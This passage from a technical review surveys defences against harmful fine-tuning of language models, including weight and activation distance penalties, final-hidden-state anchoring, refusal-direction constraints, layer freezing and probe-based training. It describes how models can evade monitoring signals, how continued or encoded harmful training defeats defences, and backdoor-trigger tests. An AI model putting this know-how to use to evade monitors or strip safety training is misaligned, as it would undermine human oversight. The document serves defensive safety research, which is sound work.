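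Retries reduce the difference further when the provider uses each result to choose the next settings, because the provider is then searching, however slowly, for a model that passes. MacDermott accepts that validation often works like this and that developers can overfit to it, but thinks this is far less of a problem than training on the measure. That is plausible for a few attempts against a fixed threshold, but less so if a provider tunes its standard recipe over thousands of jobs to get the highest pass rate.

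### When optimising the signal makes models safer

The calculations so far keep the share of unsafe runs at 10%, and a training constraint might well lower it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to MacDermott on these grounds, since the odds after a pass depend on both the likelihood ratio and the base rate, and training can change either. In this last set of invented numbers, 95% of safe runs always pass:

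| Effect of the constraint | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs that pass | Chance of harm after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint, one check at the end | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Models evade the signal | 10% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Models get safer, signal stops working | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Models get safer, signal still works | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |

Even if the signal stops working, the provider can end up with safer models than selection alone would produce. If the signal keeps working, a pass also remains good evidence. But a provider that sees only the pass rate would have trouble telling these cases apart, because the rate is about 94.5% when models evade the signal and 95% when they get safer and the signal stops working.

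Which case occurs probably depends on whether training finds a safe solution more easily than an evasive one. Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. The constraint has to be very robust if the model can do well on its task only by breaking it, but if another solution does almost as well, the constraint only has to make that solution the better option. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, for example, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8 under the simulated detector with 90% accuracy, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

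This gives some reason for optimism about customers with harmless data. Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward complying with harmful requests, so a constraint that preserves refusal conflicts little with the training objective. Encoded harmful fine-tuning rewards compliance directly, and evading the constraint may be the easier solution.

Some researchers still think training on internal signals is too risky. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes both, but tentatively favours using some of these measures in training and keeping others for evaluation. Nanda replies to the critics that all alignment training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that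 whether internals are a special case is an empirical question. Bronson Schoen answers that developers who train on the internals may have nothing left to check, whereas they could still check the internals if they trained only on behaviour.

Nanda responds that a model's internals can be measured in more than one way, so a non-linear probe might still work after a linear one has failed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that separately trained probes kept their accuracy better when the training signal came from probes than when it came from a classifier. A held-out measure is therefore more useful the less its failures overlap with those of the training signal. A second probe fitted on the same prompts as the first may miss the same harm, even if it has no influence on training.

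## Penalising distance from the original model

Distance from the original model is the simplest internal signal to constrain because it needs no labels. Constraining it relies on the common assumption that a model stays safe if it stays close to a safe model. *Surgery* (2026) describes providers' defences during fine-tuning as constraining deviation from the aligned model and filtering out harmful data. Wang and colleagues, who tracked movement towards a danger direction, cite the related idea of a "safe basin", a region of weights within which a model keeps its safety training.

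### Distance between weights

The plainest version adds the squared distance between the new weights θ and the original weights θ* to the training loss:

L(θ) = L(customer data) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

This treats every weight alike. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that too blunt. When they trained a small network on one digit-recognition task after another, the uniform penalty partly protected the old task but left the network unable to learn the new one properly. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, gives each weight its own importance Fᵢ:

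L(θ) = L(new task) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's output probabilities on the old task change when weight i changes. If two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1 and λ is 2, moving them by (0.1, 1) gives a penalty of 0.2, while moving them by (1, 0.1) gives about 10, although both moves are equally long.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to work because a large network can perform a task equally well with many different sets of weights, so a good solution to the new task probably exists close to the old weights. The same argument is a concern for a safety penalty, because if the customer's data rewards harmful answers, a harmful solution probably also exists close to the original weights.

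Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, adapted the penalty to fine-tuning services. Lisa alternates between the provider's own safety examples and the customer's data, by default for 100 and 900 steps. In each phase it adds

(ρ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

where w is the current weights and wₜ is the weights at the end of the previous phase. The reference point therefore moves during training, and the penalty does not directly limit the total distance from the original model.

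The tests of Lisa used Llama-2 7B and movie-review data, with 10% of the data replaced by harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model flags. Raising the penalty strength ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 36.3 and reduced accuracy on the reviews by about one percentage point. With the penalty but no safety examples, the harmful score averaged 32.5 across several data mixtures, compared with 39.6 for the full method, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. Elastic weight consolidation averaged only 18% accuracy in the same comparison.

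A strong enough penalty therefore preserves safety, if only because it stops the model from learning. The fine-tuned model approaches the original model as ρ grows very large. The penalty is useful only if the model can move far enough from the original to learn the customer's task without moving far enough to become harmful.

### Distance between activations

Similar weights are also an imperfect guide to similar behaviour. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, point out that two very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs. They penalise the distance between activations instead:

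d = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ; θ) − Φ(xᵢ; θ*)‖²

Here Φ collects the activations from several layers for training example xᵢ. The method worked well on image models. In tests that fine-tuned a model separately on ten classification tasks, the best version of the method slightly improved average performance on the other tasks in eight cases. But none of those tasks rewarded the model for forgetting the others, whereas training on harmful data rewards it for no longer refusing harmful requests.

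Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) provide part of the case for watching activation drift in language models. In *Vaccine*, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on data with a growing share of harmful examples and measured how far the outputs of its attention layers moved on a fixed set of safety examples. Drift and the harmful score rose together, and they conjectured that the drift had broken the safety training.

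Vaccine itself does not penalise drift while the customer's data is in use. It prepares the model beforehand, by training it to give safe answers even under the worst disturbance of a limited size:

minimise over w the maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(safety data; w, ε)

where ε is the disturbance added to the activations of each layer. This reduced the harmful score by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training. The correlation between drift and harm comes from training runs in which nothing held drift down, so it cannot show that holding drift down would prevent the harm.

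### Harm at a constant distance

*Safety Anchor*, by Guoxin Lu, Letian Sha and colleagues, tests this directly for both kinds of distance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps, once penalising weight distance and once penalising activation distance across all layers. They scored each model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data.

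| Penalty on | Training steps compared | Distance from original | Harmful score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 60 and 600 | 0.90, then 0.88 | 8, then 73 |
| Activations | 120 and 480 | About 35 both times | 12, then 59 |

A model can keep changing while its distance from the original stays constant. Suppose only two weights matter, and training first moves them from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0) and later to (0, 0.9). The distance from the start is 0.9 both times. If refusal depends only on the second weight, all of the damage happens during the second move.

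Training on 500 harmless movie-review sentences moved the model further on both measures, with a weight distance above 2, but the researchers applied no penalty in that run. The rise in harm within each harmful run is better evidence, because the penalty stayed the same throughout.

Lu and colleagues describe these constraints as strict, but they report only one strength for each. With λ at 0.01, a weight distance of 0.9 adds less than 0.01 to the loss, whereas a model that gives each target token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7 per token. A stronger penalty might have kept the harmful score down, as it did in Lisa, while making the model somewhat worse at the customer's task. Lu and colleagues also don't specify which prompts they used to measure activation drift, so the second result could be partly due to prompts that missed some of the drift. Still, the tests refute the simple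 version of the assumption, because a model can stay at a small and steady distance while it loses most of its safety training.

Blocking particular directions in weight space may not be much safer. In another experiment, the researchers allowed each weight matrix to change only within a narrow, randomly chosen subspace. Harmful training still succeeded in all eight attempts, with harmful scores above 65. The eight weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another, and the researchers take this as evidence that many independent weight changes can make the model harmful. But random directions in such a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the eight changes could still have had similar effects on the model's activations.

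### When a low reading counts against a model

Nghiem and colleagues' tests showed that, without a constraint, a fine-tuned model's distance from the original carries some information about harm. A penalty on distance can remove that information by pushing safe and unsafe models towards the same distance.

If the penalty raises the likelihood ratio above 1, a low reading makes a model more likely to be unsafe. Suppose that 10% of fine-tuning runs are unsafe, and that under the penalty 80% of the unsafe runs but only 40% of the safe ones end below the provider's limit. Of 1,000 runs, 80 unsafe and 360 safe ones pass, so about 18% of the runs that pass (80/440) are unsafe. A provider that skipped behavioural tests after a low reading would be skipping them for the riskier group.

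This is plausible because the original model may already have most of the knowledge it needs for a harmful answer. Harmful training would then mainly have to stop it from refusing, while an unfamiliar but harmless task may require more learning. The larger movement on movie reviews fits this explanation. Confirming it would require applying the same penalty to harmless and harmful data and comparing the distances, which Lu and colleagues did not do.

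### Why a small update can do a lot of damage

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain mathematically how a short move can be so harmful. They define damage as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe responses. If the original model was already as good as possible by this measure, a small change Δθ in the weights causes damage of about

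½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the full Fisher matrix for the safety data. F describes the curvature in each direction, meaning how steeply the damage grows as the weights move that way. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving 0.1 in the sharp direction does 0.5 of damage, and moving 2 in the flat direction does 0.02. The first move is 20 times shorter and does 25 times the damage, so a plain distance penalty would favour the wrong one. When they estimated F from 100 safe responses, a few directions did account for most of the curvature.

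Elastic weight consolidation also uses F, so it should measure damage better than plain distance does if the provider computes F on safety data. But it keeps only the diagonal of F, which treats each weight separately. If all four entries of a two-by-two F are 1, the damage is 2 when the weights move by (1, 1) and 0 when they move by (1, −1), but the diagonal alone gives 1 for both.

Sensitive directions alone don't explain why harmless data weakens refusal. If a model has n trainable numbers and d sensitive directions, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length in those directions. With ten sensitive directions and the 131,072 trainable numbers of the earlier LoRA example, that is less than 0.01%. Springer and colleagues reply that fine-tuning updates are not random, and that even an update that starts in a safe direction can bend towards a sensitive one.

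A small example shows how. Let a be a weight that doesn't affect safety and s one that does, both starting at zero, and let the customer's loss be

L = −a − 0.1 × a × s

At the start, changing s has no effect on the loss, so training increases only a. Once a is above zero, increasing s lowers the loss as well, and s starts to grow. After training time t, a is about t and s is about 0.05t². With a curvature of 100 in the direction of s, the damage is ½ × 100 × s², or 0.125t⁴:

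| Training time | Distance moved | Value of s | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2 |

Springer and colleagues prove that, early in training, damage grows at least 16-fold each time the distance from the original model doubles, whenever three conditions hold: safety depends on a few sharp directions, the first updates avoid them, and the curvature of the customer's loss bends later updates towards them. A provider that checks only the first updates would see nothing wrong. Training on openly harmful data, as in the stress tests of *Safety Anchor*, probably skips this slow start, because its updates can point into the sharp directions from the beginning.

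The experiments only partly support the theory. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score by applying the damage formula to each model's weight changes. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored much like openly harmful data, and most harmless datasets scored lower. With LoRA, which fine-tuning services are more likely to use, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

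Damage is not inevitable in practice either. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems changed the harmfulness score of Llama 3.2 3B only from 1.11 to 1.10, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the same training raised the score of Qwen3 1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63.

### Anchoring the final hidden state

The alternative in *Safety Anchor* is still a distance penalty, but it applies only to harmful prompts and only at the very end of the network. The final hidden state h is the activation at the last token of the prompt after the last layer, and it determines the first token of the answer. Each possible token t has a fixed vector wₜ, and the model gives it the score

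score(t) = h · wₜ

The model then turns the scores into probabilities. No later layer can change the result, so limiting how far h moves also limits how far the scores move. If h moves by 0.1 and wₜ has length 1, the token's score changes by at most 0.1. A limit at a middle layer doesn't guarantee this, because the later layers can turn nearly the same activation into a different answer.

Before fine-tuning, the provider runs K harmful prompts, called anchors, through the original model and stores their final hidden states. During fine-tuning, it keeps the new states close to the stored ones:

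L = L(customer data) + λ × (1/K) Σₖ ‖h(xₖ; θ) − h(xₖ; θ*)‖²

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues used eight anchors and set λ to 50. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes on each of four datasets (movie reviews, news topics, school mathematics and general instructions). In each dataset, 10% of the examples were harmful. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Harmful score | Task performance |
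| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| Anchoring | 5.68 | 78.17 |

Booster is meant to limit what the model can learn from harmful updates, and DeepAlign keeps the probabilities of the first few answer tokens close to the original model's. The researchers ran the older defences with their published settings, which may not suit every model. Lisa, for example, did much better on Qwen 2.5 7B, but its average harmful score of 34.8 was still higher than anchoring's 6.1.

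The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was applied. With the same loss, the harmful score was 76.8 at layer 2 and still 55.9 at layer 30 of 32, and it fell to 5.8 only at the last layer. This suggests that the two layers after layer 30 were enough to produce harmful answers, even though the penalty had kept the activations at layer 30 close to the original model's.

### How far the evidence for anchoring reaches

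Training minimises the anchor loss directly, so evidence of safety has to come from other prompts. The harmful score is based on a separate classifier's grades of answers to 1,000 requests that were neither anchors nor training examples.

Those requests were similar to the training data, however. The researchers split one collection of harmful questions, BeaverTails, into separate parts for training, anchors and testing. The questions are mostly short and direct, and the parts can overlap in subject. For example, the list of possible anchors and the sample of training questions both include a question about making a bomb. A low score on the test set is therefore good evidence about similar questions, but weaker evidence about other kinds of input, such as long conversations or other languages.

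A single anchor was enough to lower the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that harmful requests lie close together in the original model's final hidden states. The average squared distance from one anchor was about 2.5 for harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were sentences from movie reviews, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between a question and a review. Harmless questions with similar wording would have made a fairer comparison and would also have shown whether anchoring makes the model refuse too much. The anchored model did slightly better on general instructions, which suggests that it did not refuse ordinary requests on a large scale.

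The method also worked in several harder tests. With between 5% and 30% harmful data, the highest harmful score on any of three models was 10.3. The method remained effective after 50 passes through the data. In a test meant to make the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger was present, the harmful score with the trigger was 4.7 under this method, 31.4 under Lisa and 65.7 without a defence.

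Even in the trigger test, the harmful requests were in plain language, so their hidden states probably stayed near the anchors. Nobody has shown that plain-language anchors also protect against encoded harmful fine-tuning. If the original model cannot decode a disguised request, the anchors have no refusal to preserve.

The researchers also did not test a customer who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Results from other defences are a reason to run such a test. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Vaccine, by simply continuing harmful training for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, across four models and three learning rates, the model ended up more harmful than it was at the start. Those attackers hold the weights and can train for as long as they like, whereas a fine-tuning provider controls the training and can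 keep its penalty active throughout. But the results show that a defence's success against one fixed training run may be weak evidence that it will withstand a longer one.

Anchoring also constrains only the start of the answer. Tian and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often begin to refuse and then comply anyway. Their defence, SafeHold, therefore trains the model on complete refusals as well as keeping its first-token probabilities close to the original model's on eight trusted prompts. The combination worked better than either part alone in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark. The harmful score in *Safety Anchor* covers whole answers, so abandoned refusals cannot have been common on its test questions. They could still be a problem on prompts less similar to the anchors, where the original model's first-token preference for refusing may be weaker.

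## Holding the refusal direction or chosen layers fixed

A provider can constrain only the part of the model that seems to produce refusal, such as the refusal direction or a group of layers, instead of limiting how much the whole model changes. This leaves the model more freedom to learn the customer's task, but it works only if the provider has found the right part and training cannot remove refusal by changing another part.

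### How the refusal direction drifts

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, followed the refusal direction through fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA for ten passes through 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca conversations. At several checkpoints they recomputed the direction in every layer, using the method of Arditi and colleagues, and compared it with the original:

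cos θ = r(original) · r(checkpoint) / (‖r(original)‖ ‖r(checkpoint)‖)

If the direction has moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8.

The refusal direction rotated in all three models. Much of the drift came in the first pass, probably because the training error and the updates are largest then. In the Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was strongest in the middle layers, although it was also considerable in the late layers.

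A small drop in the cosine can come from the choice of prompts alone. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recomputed refusal directions from resampled prompts and mostly got cosines above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3-8B. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint avoids most of this noise. A low cosine in one layer also does not prove that the model has lost the refusal direction, because fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position where the direction is found, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

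### Penalising movement along the original direction

To reduce the drift, Du and colleagues developed a training constraint called ProCon. Before training, it records how far the activation x of each token in the customer's target answers points along the original refusal direction r, which has length one. During training, it penalises any change in that projection:

P = average over examples of Σ |r · x(now) − r · x(original)|

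L = L(customer data) + α × P

The sum covers every layer and every token of the answer. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and a token's activation moves from (1, 2) to (2, 2). Its projection rises from 2.2 to 2.8, which adds 0.6 to the penalty P. If the activation moves to (5, −1) instead, the projection stays at 2.2 and the move adds nothing to P, even though the activation has moved much further.

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models generally learned the customer's task as well as before and became moderately safer. At 1 or 2, they became safer still but did worse on the task. Because the drift was sharpest early on, Du and colleagues also tried a strong penalty at the start, followed by ten passes with no penalty. The strong phase took about four passes for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen2. Keeping a very light penalty afterwards brought only small and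 inconsistent gains.

They also added 1,000 safety examples to the data. They reason that harmless instructions mostly lie on one side of the refusal direction, so a penalty computed only on those instructions gives a weak signal. The added examples roughly halved the number of strong passes needed.

With ProCon, penalising only the last layer worked less well than penalising every layer. On Llama 2, the attack success rate was 48.3% with the last layer alone and 28.8% with all layers. In *Safety Anchor*, by contrast, the last layer was by far the best place for a penalty. But *Safety Anchor* holds the entire final hidden state in place on harmful prompts, while ProCon holds one number per token in place on the customer's own data.

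### Safety and task results

Du and colleagues tested each model on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of jailbreak. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of harmless ones, such as refusals. The table gives the average success rates. The last column shows results when the training data also included 100 examples of compliance with harmful instructions.

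| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 | Llama 2, harmful data added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% | 6.1% |
| No constraint | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| Safety examples only | 35.3% | Not reported | Not reported | 46.4% |
| Light penalty | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% | 39.8% |
| Light penalty, safety examples | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
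| Strong early penalty, safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

The constraint barely affected performance on the customer's task. On Llama 2, accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 41.6% to 66.0% without a constraint and to between 66.2% and 67.0% with the different versions of ProCon. On the other two models, every version scored within about one percentage point of unconstrained training.

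On Llama 2, adding the penalty to the safety examples lowered the success rate from 35.3% to 12.9%. Their effects are harder to separate on Llama 3, because Du and colleagues did not report results there for the safety examples alone. The light penalty did little on that model until they added the examples.

The test with harmful data was fairly mild, because the 100 harmful examples made up about 0.6% of the training data and the safety examples outnumbered them ten to one. The light penalty alone still barely reduced harmfulness. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and the average was 3.63 with the light penalty and 3.76 without it. The strong early penalty lowered the average to 2.29, and adding the safety examples lowered it to 1.61.

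### What the penalty does to the reading

ProCon also reduced the drift of the refusal direction in all three models. Du and colleagues take this and the safer behaviour as strong evidence that drift is one cause of the damage. The safer behaviour is good evidence that the method works, since the jailbreak tests had no influence on training. It is weaker evidence that drift causes some of the damage, because the penalty might help by limiting changes to the activations in general. A penalty along a random direction would have tested this, but they do not report one.

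The cosine is not exactly what training penalised. ProCon fixes projections at the tokens of the training answers, while the cosine comes from the last token of separate harmful and harmless instructions. The two could disagree even on the same prompts. Suppose the original refusal direction is (1, 0), and fine-tuning changes the average activations in one of two ways:

| | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference | Cosine with original | Change in harmful projection |
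| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful average moves sideways | (4, 4) | (0, 1) | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harmful average moves closer | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −3 |

The refusal direction rotates when the harmful average moves sideways, even though no projection has changed. If the harmful average instead moves straight towards the harmless average, the separation can shrink by three quarters while the cosine stays at 1, so a provider that tracks only the cosine would miss the change. *RefusalGuard* similarly distinguishes harmful activations leaving the region that produces refusal from a change in the region itself.

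Still, the two numbers are related closely enough that the penalty helps keep the cosine steady. So a provider that has found a cosine of 0.95 usually goes with a safe model in unconstrained runs cannot assume the same after training with ProCon. The Llama 3 result gives some reason for caution, since the light penalty reduced the drift but attacks still succeeded 62.7% of the time.

Du and colleagues measured drift in the refusal direction only after training on harmless data. It would be most informative to know whether the direction also stayed steady in the Llama 2 model that became harmful under the light penalty. If it did, that model would be a clear example of a constraint that keeps the reading normal without keeping the model safe.

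A reading taken after the strong early phase and ten ordinary passes may be more informative than one taken under a constant penalty, because the direction could move again during those passes. The provider would still have to calibrate the reading on runs that used the same schedule.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a test of whether refusal still depends on the direction. At each checkpoint it removes the current refusal direction from the activations and computes

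dependence = 1 − (refusal rate with the direction removed / normal refusal rate)

If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests normally but only 20% without the direction, the dependence is 0.75. A cosine cannot measure this dependence. But the test requires the model to write answers, which removes much of the efficiency advantage of internal signals, and the normal refusal rate already measures behaviour directly.

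### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that it is not enough to constrain either weights or activations alone. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. Leaving out the non-linear step that follows, small changes in both alter the output by about

Δy ≈ W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

If W₀ is 2 and h₀ is 3, the output is 6. Increasing h by 0.5 adds 1.0 to the output, and increasing W by 0.1 adds 0.3. A constraint on W removes only the 0.3 increase.

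For a fixed prompt, however, a layer's input can change only if fine-tuning has changed weights earlier in the network. Freezing every weight would be enough, so the argument applies only to constraints that leave some weights free. Peng and colleagues' constraint leaves weights free because it covers only one matrix in each layer it protects.

The method first records the inputs that a weight matrix receives when the original model refuses harmful prompts. During training, it removes from each update the part that would change the matrix's output for those inputs. For example, if all harmful prompts gave the input (1, 0), an update with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) would become (0, 3) and (0, 4). The matrix's output for harmful prompts would stay the same, but its output for other inputs could still change.

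For the activations, they use a sparse autoencoder to find 100 features associated with refusal, and add a penalty on how much these features change on harmful prompts:

L = L(customer data) + λ × average of ‖z(now) − z(original)‖²

Here z contains the strengths of those features. The experiments compared the two constraints separately and together on three harmless datasets, using the same kind of harmful score as in the tests of Lisa.

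| Model | No defence | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 | 19.3 | 31.9 | 23.8 |

Either constraint alone prevented much of the damage. Combining them helped on Gemma, but on Mistral the weight constraint alone did better than both together. The experiments support using both constraints on some models, but give weaker support to the claim that neither is sufficient alone.

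The combined method also gave some protection against openly harmful data. On Llama 2 7B, its harmful score was 10.5 when 5% of the training examples were harmful and 30.8 when half were, compared with 72.7 and 82.0 without a defence. In a separate test of training settings, a higher learning rate raised the method's harmful score from 35 to 68, so a provider should not let customers choose the rate freely.

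Peng and colleagues also report that, on separate harmful prompts, their method kept activations closer to the original model's than other defences did. Training had penalised nearly the same quantity, so this is mostly evidence that the penalty generalised to new prompts. The harmful score is better evidence of safety because it is based on the model's answers.

### An angle that training did not penalise

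SafeHold, the defence from Tian and colleagues, constrains only the model's output probabilities. Its loss is

L = L(customer data) + 0.6 × L(first token) + 1.0 × L(refusal)

The last two terms act on SafeHold's eight harmful prompts, one on the first answer token and the other on the complete refusal.

Tian and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful examples each, then measured the angle between each model's harmfulness directions before and after training. They computed the directions from 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests not used in training. The angle averaged 54.4° without a defence and 20.4° with SafeHold (cosines of about 0.58 and 0.94). For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 69° without SafeHold and 25° with it.

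Neither term in the loss contains this angle, so its reduction is stronger evidence than a steady cosine under ProCon. This evidence is not fully independent of the loss, because the output probabilities depend on the same activations, and preserving refusal may preserve the direction as a side effect. The probability that an answer opens with a refusal also recovered, but that probability is much closer to what the loss trains directly.

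SafeHold also reduced harmful behaviour. The models complied with 95.1% of malicious coding requests after undefended training and 23.1% after training with SafeHold. The original models had complied with 52.0%. On these tests, they were therefore less safe at an angle of 0° than the defended models were at 20°. The angle measures how well a model has preserved its original representation of harmfulness, so a provider still has to find out how safe the original was.

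Constraining an output signal more strongly did not reliably reduce compliance either. With only the first-token term, Llama 3.1 complied with 76.7% of requests at a weight of 0.6, 47.2% at 1.5 and 92.4% at 3.0. Across the five models, compliance at the standard weights averaged 71.9% with the first-token term alone and 43.3% with the refusal term alone, so most of the protection came from training on complete refusals.

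### Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

Another approach is to find the layers that matter for refusal and stop fine-tuning from changing them. Lee and colleagues looked for these layers by activation patching. They ran the original model and the harmfully fine-tuned model on the same text, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's, both for the prompt and for every token of the answer. If the fine-tuned model then refused, its layers above the patched one could still produce a refusal when given the original model's activations.

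On Llama 3.1 8B, refusal returned quite suddenly as deeper layers were patched. Patching layer 12 restored it for at most 5% of harmful requests, while patching layer 15 restored it for 77% to 91%. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching the last layer. Activations from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusal, so the effect did not come from inserting just any healthy activations.

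To test freezing as a defence, Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the model's 32 layers (0 to 17), which include the transition depth, and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. The model refused only 0% to 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% originally, and the transition depth moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Five other models, frozen at their own transition depths, refused at most 4% of harmful requests, and their transitions also moved above the frozen layers.

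Every internal signal from the frozen layers is the same as in the original model. Drift there is zero on any prompt, a frozen probe gives unchanged scores, and the refusal direction has a cosine of 1 with the original. A provider that monitored only those layers would detect no change, even though the model had almost entirely stopped refusing.

Freezing reduced the harm somewhat. On OLMo 2 13B, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Some answers restated the request and said it was illegal, without refusing or complying, so Lee and colleagues measured refusal and unsafe answers separately.

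The failure did not depend on Lee and colleagues' choice of layers. An earlier method, SPPFT, identifies a band of "safety layers" in the middle of the network and freezes them. When Lee and colleagues froze the published bands in four models and trained on harmful examples, the models refused at most 19% of harmful requests. Freezing all but the last one or two layers preserved a good deal of refusal in two OLMo models, but little in the other four models.

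Patching thus shows where refusal can be restored after a particular training run, but it doesn't show that training must change that place to remove refusal. Protecting a single direction may likewise not be enough to preserve refusal. On Llama 3.1, adding the original refusal direction back to the fine-tuned model raised refusal to 37% at best. Restoring only the main direction of the difference between the two models' activations also recovered little refusal on Llama, although on OLMo 2 13B it worked nearly as well as restoring the whole difference.

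### Accidents and intent

Freezing worked much better when only a few examples were harmful. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 100 examples with different harmful shares:

| Harmful share | Refusal, no layers frozen | Refusal, layers 0 to 17 frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

When 5% of the training data was harmful, the model still learned the legitimate task. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network preserved only 2% to 6% of refusal, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

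The 5% figure may not carry over to larger datasets, because it amounts to only five harmful examples. With purely harmful data, freezing also worked at five and ten examples and failed by 25. This suggests that the number of harmful examples matters at least as much as their share. At 5%, a customer with 10,000 examples could accidentally include 500 harmful ones, a case Lee and colleagues did not test.

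Ordinary training choices can also make a defence fail. Lee and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models by removing the two largest components of each weight change. This worked on four models after short training runs. But on Llama 3.1, with an adapter covering more of the weights, the repaired model's refusal rate fell from 85% after one pass through the data to 34% after eight. To predict when the repair would fail, they built a detector based on the shape of the weight change. At a 5% false positive rate on harmless fine-tunes, it caught only three of 14 failures. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful training that was not designed to get around the repair.

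These constraints are most useful when the customer's data is harmless or contains a few harmful examples by mistake, because removing refusal then does little to improve performance on the task. A customer who wants a harmful model can add more harmful examples, and freezing then fails quickly. The combined constraint and SafeHold work better against openly harmful data, probably because they keep using harmful prompts throughout training, but neither stops all harmful compliance.

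None of these experiments tested encoded harmful fine-tuning. The combined constraint and SafeHold rely on harmful prompts in plain language, so they have the same gap as anchoring. ProCon applies to whatever data the customer submits, but it would hold encoded examples at the projections they had in the original model, which may not have decoded them well enough to refuse.

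## Training a model against a probe

A refusal direction reflects one behaviour, but a provider can fit a probe for any property it has labelled examples of, such as harmfulness or dishonesty in text. The provider can then train the model to keep the probe's score low. The effect on behaviour depends heavily on whether the provider refits the probe during training, how the training objective uses the score, and whether the probe reads the model being trained or an unchanged copy.

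### The training loop

At ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, Libon and colleagues, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), used probes to make harmful models safer. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal direction, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had never learned to refuse. They fitted the first probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and then repeated four steps up to 50 times:

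1. The current model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activation at every token of those answers.
3. A LoRA update changes the model to lower the loss.
4. The researchers either refit the probe on the changed model or leave it alone.

The loss has two parts:

L = L(probe) + β × L(KL)

L(probe) = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h))

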